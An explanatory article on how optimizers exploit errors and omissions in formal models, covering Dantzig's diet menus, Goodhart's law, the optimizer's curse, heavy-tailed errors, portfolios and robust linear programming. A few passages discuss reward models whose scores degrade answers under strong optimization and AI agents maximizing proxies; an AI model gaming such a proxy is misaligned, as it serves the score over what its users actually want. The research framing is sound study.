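# How strong optimization exploits what a formal model leaves out

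## A real goal turned into a formal problem

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to find the best of many possible decisions. Airlines use it to assign crews to flights, and refineries use it to decide how much of each crude oil to blend. Somebody first has to write the situation down as a formal problem by choosing decision variables (the quantities to decide), an objective (a formula to make as large or as small as possible) and constraints (conditions the decision must meet). A program called a solver then returns the best decision that the constraints allow.

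The solver works only on the formal problem, which doesn't include the purpose behind it or anything its author took for granted. If the formal problem differs from the real one, the solver still gives the best answer to the formal problem, but that answer may be poor or even unusable for the people who asked. Practitioners of operations research, which applies these methods to planning and logistics, encountered this almost as soon as they had computers.

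### Linear programs and their corners

In a linear program, the objective and the constraints are all sums of the variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. A small example comes from Queen Mary University of London's *Solutions of Linear Programs*, a set of lecture notes, and it is easiest to picture as a bakery's plan for the day. The bakery makes x₁ trays of rolls and x₂ trays of loaves, and earns one unit of profit on each tray it sells. A tray of rolls needs one hour in the oven, a tray of loaves needs two, and the oven is free for six hours. The shop that buys the bread will take at most three more trays of rolls than of loaves. In symbols:

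- maximize x₁ + x₂
- subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6 (oven hours) and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3 (the shop's limit)
- with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

The pairs (x₁, x₂) that meet every constraint make up the feasible set, which here is a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 3). All plans with the same profit lie on one straight line, and higher profits correspond to parallel lines further out. The furthest line that still touches the region meets it at a corner, or along a whole edge if the lines are parallel to that edge. Either way, some corner gives the highest profit. The profits at the four corners are 0, 3, 5 and 3, so the best plan is four trays of rolls and one of loaves.

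The general proof starts with an optimal plan that lies strictly between two other feasible plans. Because the objective is linear, its value at the optimal plan is a weighted average of its values at the other two. Neither of those values can be higher than the optimum, so all three are equal. We can therefore move along the line through these plans, without changing the objective's value, until we reach a constraint. Repeating this leads to a plan that doesn't lie strictly between any two other feasible plans, which is a corner.

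At a corner, some constraints are active, which Udell (2025) defines in *LP Geometry* as having zero slack, or no unused part of the limit. At (4, 1), the bakery uses all six oven hours and sends the shop as many extra rolls as it will take, so both constraints are active. Corners also limit how many variables can be nonzero. If a linear program has an optimal solution and m constraints, not counting the requirement that no variable be negative, then it has an optimal solution in which at most m variables are nonzero, however many variables there are.

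Now suppose the baker forgets to write down the shop's limit. The oven alone permits six trays of rolls and no loaves, and the solver returns that plan with a profit of 6. The shop takes only three of the six trays, so the bakery earns 3 instead of the 5 it would have earned with the correct formal problem. Leaving out a constraint enlarges the feasible set. The best value over a larger set is never worse, so the solver's output makes the omission look like an improvement.

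### Stigler's diet and Dantzig's

In 1945 the economist George Stigler asked what the cheapest adequate diet would cost. He had nine nutritional standards and the prices of 77 foods, but no method for finding the minimum, so he worked by trial and elimination and arrived at $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method for solving linear programs. It moves from corner to neighbouring corner of the set of allowed solutions while the objective improves. Stigler's problem became its first large test. According to the University of Cambridge's *History of the Diet Problem*, nine clerks with desk calculators needed 120 man-days to find the true minimum of $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's figure.

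Both diets contain only five foods. They share wheat flour, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans; Stigler's fifth food was evaporated milk, and the exact solution's was beef liver. This monotony is partly due to the geometry of the problem, since with nine constraints at least one cheapest diet always has nine foods or fewer. The formal problem also gives variety no value.

Stigler deliberately left out palatability, variety, the prestige of certain foods and other cultural matters, to separate the cost of physical need from the cost of everything else. Professional dieticians of his day included them, and their low-cost diets cost "about two or three times as much" as his, according to a passage from his article quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. He added that nobody recommended his diets to anyone. The minimum-cost diet was a sound answer to his narrow question, and would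 have been a mistake only if somebody had served it.

Dantzig meant to eat his. In the early 1950s, when he worked at the RAND Corporation in California, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a linear program choose his meals. He told the story in *The Diet Problem* (1990), an essay from which Conversable Economist reprints long passages. Money no longer mattered, so he replaced the objective. The trouble with diets, he reasoned, is hunger, and the thing to maximize was the feeling of being full. For this he needed a number for each food, and after much thought he settled on its weight minus the weight of the water in it. If w is the weight of one unit of a food, h the weight of its water and x the number of units eaten, the objective was

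f = (w₁ − h₁)x₁ + (w₂ − h₂)x₂ + … ,

with one term for each of more than 500 foods. The constraints kept the nutritional requirements and held the total under 1,500 calories a day. Dantzig had the data punched into cards and ran the program on RAND's IBM 701, an early commercial computer. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought him crazy: people in their trade solved such models for others to follow.

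The first menu was odd but edible, except that it also called for 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig traced this to his data source, which listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero. Every pound of vinegar therefore counted as a pound of solid food. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. (The amount is strange even so. Spread over 500 gallons, 1,500 calories come to less than one calorie per litre, so either the table also gave vinegar almost no calories or the figure grew in the telling. Dantzig wrote the story down nearly forty years later.)

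On the second day the menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig stirred four into a cup of hot water, tasted it and spat it out. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day, and he wrote that this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

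The third menu called for two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig's wife, Anne, doubted that he would reach the hospital alive if he ate that much, and allowed him a couple of cupfuls. He then put an upper bound on bran, and the fourth menu was almost identical except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran, apparently because the two have similar nutrients. Anne then composed her own diet, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds on it.

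The solver was finding the foods for which dry weight was the worst guide to a satisfying meal. When the objective is to maximize dry weight and calories are limited, a food scores roughly in proportion to its dry weight per calorie. Salt has weight but no calories, and much of bran is fibre, which has few usable calories.

### Wrong numbers and missing parts

Any difference between the formal problem and the real one is a formulation error. The vinegar entry was a parameter error, because the formal problem included the water content of vinegar but had the wrong number for it. Stigler's data had errors of this kind too, since he treated each food as uniform while noting that an Ontario apple has four times as much vitamin C as a Jonathan apple of the same weight. The bouillon came from a structural error, meaning that something was missing from the formal problem or had the wrong form. The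 problem had no constraint on salt, so correcting the numbers in Dantzig's table would not have limited it.

Dantzig's patch limited bouillon cubes but still set no limit on salt, so any other salty food on the list could take their place. The same problem arose with bran and molasses. The real limit was how much a human gut can stand, but the patch limited only bran, and the solver switched to the nearest substitute, molasses. Bounding a single variable rules out one bad solution, but the next-best solution may be bad for the same reason.

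Missing variables have the opposite effect to missing constraints. Stigler's price list left out nearly all fresh fruit, along with nuts and fresh fish, and he was sure that a fuller list would have lowered the cost of the diet. With this kind of omission, the solver returns a usable menu rather than an absurd one, so nobody has reason to complain that it missed a better one.

The distinction between a wrong number and a missing constraint matters because it affects what an analyst can do about the error. An analyst can attach a margin of error to a number in a table, and robust optimization uses such margins to find decisions that hold up across a stated range of values. Nobody can attach a margin to a constraint that has not occurred to them. The distinction is not a strict one, since a missing limit on salt is formally the same as a limit wrongly set to infinity. The two kinds of error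 also interact, because a sensible limit on total intake would have made the vinegar entry almost harmless. The doctor's answer about salt explains how constraints come to be left out. He and everyone else who had ever used the requirements knew about the limit, but they had left it to common sense, which the IBM 701 did not have.

### Fidelity and optimization strength

Let V(x) denote how good a decision x is by the true goal, meaning what the people concerned want from the decision, whether or not anyone has written it down. The formal objective is f(x). A decision that breaks an unwritten limit has a very low V. We call f a proxy when it is a measurable quantity that stands in for V, as dry weight stood in for a satisfying diet.

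Fidelity is how closely f and the written constraints match V over the solutions that the solver may reach. If f and V use the same scale and never differ by more than ε over those solutions, then the solver's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best reachable one, because f can be ε too high for the chosen solution and ε too low for the best one. A small average error gives no such guarantee, because the solver may return one of the few solutions where the error is large. Often the scales differ, as pounds of dry food and contentment do, and fidelity then depends on whether f puts the reachable solutions in nearly the same order as V.

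A correlation between f and V in everyday cases is therefore weak evidence about the choice that maximizes f. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, a positive correlation between a proxy and the true value in some reference population does not establish that the choice with the highest proxy value also has the highest true value. The paper also notes that not every proxy turns harmful, since the outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. Dry weight may well be a fair guide to fullness across ordinary dinners, but Dantzig's solver was not restricted to ordinary dinners.

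*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures something related in bits. It studies AI agents that maximize a proxy for their designer's preferences, and it uses the mutual information between the proxy and the preferences, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. The designer must supply at least that much information to specify the proxy. Mutual information measures how much of V is captured in f, but by itself it does not show where the remaining errors are, and their location can determine which solution a solver finds.

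Optimization strength is how far a search pushes f. The crudest measure is the number of candidates compared. For a planner that acts over time, another is the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it adds up f. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a more general measure, based on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. It counts how many times the full set of outcomes must be halved to reach that share. Each halving is one bit, so an outcome in the top millionth represents about 20 bits. One reader objected at the time that the measure ignores the number of trials, and it does depend only on the result, so a lucky guess and a year of computing score the same if they reach the same outcome. The measure also needs a baseline, since "all possible outcomes" can be weighted in many ways. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*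 uses a default distribution, which can represent what one would expect if nobody acted. For an exact solver on a continuous feasible set, the number of bits is usually infinite because the optimum is a single point in a continuum, so the breadth of the feasible set is more informative.

A third family of measures tracks how far the search departs from ordinary behaviour. Engineers who work with language models often draw N answers to the same question and keep the one that scores highest on f. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds how far this moves the distribution of answers from where it started. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. With natural logarithms, the bound is about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand, so drawing a hundred times as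 many answers makes it only about four times as large.

Fidelity depends on the strength of the search, because f only has to be faithful over the solutions the search can reach, and a stronger search reaches more of them. The same f can be faithful enough for somebody choosing among six recipes and far from faithful enough for a solver that can choose any quantity of 500 foods. Anne Dantzig took suggestions from the menus and then judged them by what she knew about food, which brought V back into the choice, so her success doesn't quite prove that a weaker search on the same objective works better.

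### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same difficulty in public policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is due to Marilyn Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes. Both versions leave open why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

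- Regressional: selecting for a high f also selects for errors that happen to raise f.
- Extremal: very high values of f lie in a region where the usual relation between f and V no longer holds.
- Causal: the decision itself changes the relation between f and V.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the fact that somebody is steering by f.

The vinegar is closest to the regressional case. It ranked first among 500 foods because of a mistake in its entry, although Manheim and Garrabrant have random noise in mind, and a clerical zero is a cruder error. They regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure, and its effect on estimates is known as the optimizer's curse. The bouillon and the bran are extremal cases, because dry weight may indicate how filling a normal meal is but not how filling 200 bouillon cubes are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference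 between the two kinds to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

Dantzig's diet problem did not involve the other two kinds of failure, causal and adversarial. For a causal case, Manheim and Garrabrant suggest a planner who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Putting bouillon on Dantzig's menu did not change how salty it was. Their adversarial example is the story, possibly apocryphal, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. No grocer knew what Dantzig was maximizing, but if thousands of households had bought their food by dry weight per calorie, someone would have started selling them sawdust as food.

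## Choosing the best of many uncertain estimates

Vinegar topped Dantzig's first menu because of a blunder in one table entry. Ordinary imprecision has a similar but milder effect. Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects, and its estimates are right on average. The project with the highest estimate will still tend to be worth less than its estimate, because an overestimate probably helped it rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and argued that decision analysts did not understand it well.

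### Why the highest estimate is too high

Let Vᵢ be the true value of option i and fᵢ its estimate. Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean what an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. For example, a $50,000 consulting study may estimate a value that would cost millions to calculate. The estimates are unbiased if each fᵢ would average Vᵢ over many repetitions of the study.

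Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this is not enough. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

f_w − V_w ≥ f_w − V_b ≥ f_b − V_b.

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the right one because w has the highest estimate. The last quantity averages zero because b is the same option in every repetition and its estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment, f_w − V_w, is therefore at least zero, and is positive whenever errors can push another option's estimate above b's. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

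In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so the highest estimate exceeds the true value seven times in eight. On average, it is too high by 0.85. This average is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and about 3.24 for a thousand, so disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly.

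Equal true values are the worst case, because there is no better option for the estimates to reveal. Smith and Winkler also simulated options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. An error in the simulation made their published figures wrong, and they corrected them in 2007. At Δ = 1, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. At Δ = 2, the expected disappointment is 0.21, not 0.05. The incorrect figures match the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option. That gap leaves out the loss from picking a worse option, and this loss makes up more than half of the disappointment at Δ = 1.

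Errors that the options share do less harm. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same estimate of the oil in the ground, an error in that estimate raises or lowers all the plans together. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. A solver that compares a million solutions to one formal problem therefore may not face a million independent errors, because the same few uncertain numbers enter all the solutions.

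Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the mistake is in the forecast and the choice may still be sensible. But people often use the forecast to justify the whole scheme. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the gains that researchers have promised from optimized refugee matching, which assigns refugees to places by their predicted outcomes. If researchers use the same predictions to choose the assignment and to score it, the errors that influenced the choice also inflate the score. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions for contracts, where the lowest bidder has often underestimated the cost.

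### More options, more disappointment and a better choice

Suppose the true values also vary, with V and the error e independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate f = V + e then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Among 1,000 options, the highest estimate is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because V and e have the same distribution, each contributes half of this on average, so the chosen option's true value averages about 2.3.

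| Options compared | Winning estimate | True value of the chosen option | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Disappointment and the value of what the chooser gets both grow from row to row. A chooser who stopped at ten options to avoid disappointment would give up more than half of the gain available from a thousand.

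With other variances and some dependence between V and e, the expected true value is the estimate multiplied by

(σᵥ² + c) / (σᵥ² + σₑ² + 2c),

where σᵥ² and σₑ² are the variances of V and e, and c is their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive this ratio for selection above a high threshold. They assume that V varies more than e, which keeps the ratio positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. If σᵥ² = 1, σₑ² = 4 and c = −1.5, the ratio is −0.25, and every extra point on the estimate lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. Even well-behaved normal errors can therefore make harder selection harmful, if they are large and tend to favour bad options.

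### Errors with heavy tails

When true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing the highest estimate works well because extreme values are very rare. An estimate of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to come from a true value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3 as from an average option and an error of 4.6. High estimates therefore usually belong to good options that were also overestimated.

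An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as in a power law where that probability falls like 1/x³. For such errors, one enormous error is more likely than a fairly large error combined with an unusually good option. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if V and e are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold for selection rises. The chooser then does no better than by picking at random. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without bound.

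The proof of the heavy-tailed result depends on how slowly the tail falls off. An option of value v passes a threshold t if its error exceeds t − v. When t is far out in a heavy tail, an option with v = 0 is almost as likely to pass as one with v = 2, so passing gives almost no information about v.

A crude example shows how considering more options can lead to a worse choice. The true values are normal with variance 1, as before, and the estimates are exact, except that a data-entry slip adds 100 to one in a thousand at random. The option with the highest estimate is then worth about 1.5 on average when there are ten options, and about 2.3 when there are a hundred. With a thousand options, there is a 63% chance that at least one estimate contains a slip, and the average falls to about 1.4. The average would eventually recover in a very large search, because the slips are all the same size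 and the search could choose the best option among those with slips. With heavy-tailed errors it would not recover, because a larger search would keep finding larger errors.

The size of the errors can therefore matter less than the shape of their distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask how selective one can be before f stops tracking V among the options that remain. If the overall correlation between f and V is 0.99 and the errors are normally distributed, some useful correlation remains until the selection keeps only about one option in 50 billion. If the errors instead follow a power law with a heavier tail than the values, their rough rule is to keep at least the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely with such errors would require a correlation of 0.99995. A correlation measured on ordinary cases can't distinguish the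 two kinds of error because it barely reflects the tail.

Limiting how far the search departs from ordinary behaviour may not help either. Kwa and colleagues start with a heavy-tailed distribution of scores whose mean is zero, and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t. For large t, this lifts the average score to at least about c. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the original probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. A search can therefore reach any average score with almost no divergence from the original distribution.

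Both of Kwa and colleagues' results on selection assume that the error is independent of the true value, V, and their counterexample shows how easily the good result fails without this assumption. In it, V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high estimates then come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so the best options, whose estimates are exact, are rarely selected. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true value as 0, but it is 1, because a very high estimate is most likely when V is near the top of the noisy range. Their point still holds, since the true value levels off at 1 however hard one selects.

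Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large errors go with low true values. The true value is never below zero, the error follows a power law, and harder selection drives the expected true value down to zero. In this example, the expected value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so tail weight alone does not determine the damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every true value but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. The expected true value then falls without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for this outcome, whereas Kwa and colleagues use it for a return to the average.

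Kwa and colleagues tested whether errors have heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers as people would. The scores for tens of thousands of random strings and generated answers were mostly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier experiments by other researchers had found that optimizing strongly enough for such scores lowers the quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, which would make independence the less realistic of the two assumptions. This matters to engineers who keep the best-scoring of n answers, because they too are selecting by a noisy estimate.

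### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each estimate before comparing it with the others. It requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for an option's value before anyone has studied it. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the error is normal with variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + k(f − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards m. In the example with 1,000 options, k is one half, so the winning estimate shrinks from 4.6 to 2.3, which is what the winning option is worth on average.

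The corrected estimate is free of the curse because it is the average true value among all cases with the same data. The choice depends only on those data, so learning that an option was chosen adds no information about its true value.

If all the estimates are equally precise, shrinkage corrects the forecast but leaves the order of the options unchanged. When precision varies, it can also change which option is chosen. Suppose that m = 0 and τ² = 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.2. The second option is the better choice, although its original estimate was only half as high. Smith and Winkler describe this method, which discounts noisier estimates more heavily, as "disciplined skepticism".

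Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. The variance of a large set of estimates is τ² + σ², so an analyst who knows σ² can subtract it to find τ². Gelman and two co-authors independently used a related approach, hierarchical Bayesian inference, in a 2007 paper on decision trees. Estimating the prior from the options works only if they are comparable enough to share a prior and the analyst knows how imprecise the estimates are. If an analyst in the thousand-option example believed that σ was 0.5 when it was really 1, they would subtract too little and get a τ² of 1.75. They would still forecast about 4.0 for an option worth 2.3.

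The shrinkage formula with a constant k also assumes normal errors. If the error has a heavy tail and the value does not, the right correction discounts extreme estimates almost entirely. An estimate of 50 may then have a lower corrected value than an estimate of 4, which makes choosing the highest raw estimate the wrong rule. Shrinkage applies only to quantities in the formal problem, so it could not have supplied the limit on salt that Dantzig's model lacked.

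### Optimized portfolios

Investment offers a demanding test, because researchers can choose a portfolio with data up to one month and see what it would have earned in the next. In the model that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor weighs expected return against variance. If μ lists the expected returns of N assets above the risk-free rate, Σ is their covariance matrix and γ is the investor's aversion to risk, the investor chooses the holdings x that maximize

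xᵀμ − (γ/2) xᵀΣx.

The solution is x = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ. Nobody knows μ and Σ, so the simplest approach is to use averages from past data and treat them as exact.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compares optimized portfolios with the rule of putting 1/N of one's wealth into each of N assets. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an example with two assets that each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and whose correlation is 0.99. The right portfolio is half of each. Suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead. Each holding is proportional to the asset's own estimated return minus 0.99 times the other's, which gives 1.08 for the first asset and −0.91 for the second. Scaled to add up to 100%, the portfolio is 635% of the first asset and −535% of the second, where a negative holding means selling borrowed shares.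 The one-point error leads to a bet of several times the investor's wealth on what appears to be a nearly riskless opportunity. Richard Michaud drew attention to this "error-maximizing" behaviour in 1989.

DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 models on seven datasets of monthly returns. Each month, they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, formed the portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. Their measures included the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the exercise with data up to 2023 and deducted trading costs. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from both studies for the plain Markowitz portfolio.

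| Assets | Study | Optimized, judged on the same data | Optimized, judged on later data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| US sectors | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Country indexes | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Country indexes | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| US stock portfolios and four factors | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
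| US stock portfolios and four factors | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The same-data column, which DeMiguel and colleagues treat as performance without estimation error, is better read as an inflated forecast, because the same returns are used to choose the portfolio and to evaluate it. The true optimum is probably lower, so part of the drop between the columns was never a real loss.

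Their algebra shows how much data the optimizer needs. If the investor knows Σ and has to estimate only μ from M months of data, equal weights do better on average whenever

S*² − S₁² < N/M,

where S* is the Sharpe ratio of the ideal portfolio and S₁ that of equal weights. With 25 assets and 120 months, N/M is about 0.21. If equal weights have a monthly ratio of 0.18, the ideal portfolio would need one of nearly 0.5 to make optimization worthwhile. For values typical of the US stock market, with Σ uncertain too, the investor would need more than 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. Fewer assets help, because there is less to estimate and equal weighting spreads risk less effectively.

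One of the 14 models used shrinkage, pulling each asset's average return towards a common value with a weight between 0.31 and 0.66 on that value, but it performed only slightly better than plain optimization. The remaining differences between assets were still large enough to produce extreme holdings. Ignoring expected returns and minimizing variance worked better, especially with a ban on negative holdings. Such a ban is itself a kind of shrinkage, because stopping the optimizer from selling an asset short has the same effect as raising that asset's expected return. Distributionally robust methods are instead meant to provide a guarantee about performance on data not used in the optimization.

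In the newer data, Gelmini and Uberti found more strategies that beat equal weights than the original study had, which they attribute to more volatile markets, but still none that did so across all datasets and measures. Even the plain portfolio's success in the last row of the table depends on the measure. Its certainty-equivalent return, the riskless return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, was 0.34% a month, against 0.80% for equal weights.

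Other researchers, including Yuan and Zhou in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, have proposed rules designed to beat equal weights. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li tested 13 such "outperformers" on 6,000 datasets sampled from US stocks. None beat equal weights consistently, and most did worse overall. Each rule won by a statistically significant margin in at most 10% of the datasets. The optimizer's curse may also partly explain the original successes, since a researcher who tries many rules on a few datasets and publishes the best one is selecting the highest of many noisy estimates.

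## Small numerical errors at an exact optimum

A project whose value was overestimated can usually still go ahead, even if it disappoints. An error in a constraint can do more damage, because a plan that satisfies the written constraint may violate the real one. The nominal optimum, the best solution if every number in the formal problem is exact, is especially vulnerable to such errors. In some problems, an error in the fourth digit is enough to make it unusable.

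### Constraint 372

PILOT4 is a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public collection of problems for testing solvers. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) examines its constraint 372, which requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.387405. Most of the weights are numbers like −8.598819, which probably describe some technical process or forecast. Nobody is likely to know them to more than three or four digits. One variable, x₈₈₀, has a weight of exactly 1, which probably reflects the structure of the problem and has no error.

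The commercial solver CPLEX returned an optimal solution in which eight of the constraint's variables are nonzero. Multiplying each value by its weight gives the following contributions.

| Variable | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₈₈₀ | 104,958.3 | 1 | 104,958.3 |
| x₈₂₇ | 6,240.5 | −8.598819 | −53,660.8 |
| x₈₇₀ | 14,250.0 | −1.712592 | −24,404.4 |
| x₈₇₁ | 25,910.0 | −0.401597 | −10,405.4 |
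| x₈₂₈ | 3,624.6 | −1.88789 | −6,842.9 |
| x₈₄₉ | 174,397.0 | −0.031883 | −5,560.3 |
| x₈₂₆ | 255.6 | −15.79081 | −4,036.3 |
| x₈₂₉ | 18.2 | −1.362417 | −24.8 |

The negative terms add up to about 104,935. Subtracting them from 104,958 leaves 23.4, which is exactly what the constraint requires.

Suppose the seven negative weights are accurate only to within 0.1%. If the true weights are all 0.1% larger in size, the sum falls by 0.1% of 104,935, or 104.9, to about −81.5 instead of 23.4. That is a shortfall of roughly 450% of the required amount. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, attribute the 450% shortfall to errors of 0.01%, but errors that small could cause a shortfall of only 45%.

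The seven errors are unlikely to all point the same way, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1%. The solution broke the constraint in half of all trials, and by more than 150% in 18% of all trials. They report a mean violation of 125%, but this must be the mean over only the trials in which the constraint failed. Their formula counts the other trials as zero, which would give about 63%.

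PILOT4 is an extreme case, but other problems in the collection have the same weakness. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested 90 NETLIB problems. They had no record of which coefficients were uncertain, so as a rule of thumb they treated those in equality constraints as exact, along with any equal to a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They varied all the others at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal optimum then broke some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in PILOT4, which must be for a constraint other than 372.

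These percentages can overstate the damage, because they compare the shortfall with a right-hand side that may be very small. In constraint 372, a shortfall of 105 is only 0.1% of x₈₈₀. If somebody could raise x₈₈₀ by that much after learning the true weights, and no other constraint prevented it, the plan would be usable. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that all decisions are final before the true data are known and that no violation is tolerable, which is true of a bridge but often not of a production plan.

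Some of the sensitivity may also come from redundancies in how people wrote the problems. Keil and Jansson (2006) report that after preprocessing, only 19% of the NETLIB problems remain ill-conditioned, meaning acutely sensitive to small changes in the data. But preprocessing doesn't give an active constraint any slack, so even a well-conditioned problem can have an optimum that violates a constraint half the time when the data contain small errors.

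### No slack and large cancelling terms

A solver leaves slack in a constraint only if using it up would not improve the objective. Otherwise it uses all the slack, and any error in the harmful direction then breaks the constraint. The risk grows with the number of such constraints. If ten constraints have no slack and their errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten hold is 1 in 1,024.

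An error in a constraint with slack does no harm until it exceeds the slack. Gurobi's *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, a guide from the maker of another commercial solver, compares two changes to a two-variable problem. Changing the right-hand side of one constraint enlarges the feasible set but leaves the optimum where it was. Changing a coefficient in another constraint tilts its line and moves the optimal corner. The further the corner is from the point about which the line turns, the further a given tilt moves it.

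The size of the terms matters as well. If each uncertain coefficient aⱼ has a relative error of at most ε, the left side of a constraint can change by as much as

ε × (|a₁x₁| + |a₂x₂| + … + |aₙxₙ|).

This formula adds the sizes of the terms, so its value can be large even when positive and negative terms cancel in the constraint. The solver checks only the constraint, so it does not avoid solutions in which enormous terms almost cancel.

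Suppose a power station produces 100,000 tonnes of steam a day and must reserve 100 tonnes to heat a nearby town. A solver that maximizes electricity sends the other 99,900 tonnes to the turbines. If the boilers produce 0.1% less than the model assumes, the turbines use all the steam and the town gets none. More generally, if two opposing activities together earn even a small profit per unit, the solver increases both until it reaches some other limit. The portfolio that held 635% of one asset and −535% of another arose in a similar way.

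The same thing happens when the data are exact but nobody can implement the solution exactly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 concentric rings by choosing a weight for each ring's signal. The combined response had to stay between 0.9 and 1 within 13 degrees of vertical. Subject to that constraint, the solver reduced the strongest response at angles up to 70 degrees above the horizontal to 0.018. They then changed each weight at random by up to 0.1%. In 100 trials, the strongest unwanted response ranged from 97 to 536. Errors of 0.1% can produce a response of 536 only if the absolute values of the 40 terms add up to at least 536,000, in a direction where the exact weights make the terms sum to no more than 0.018.

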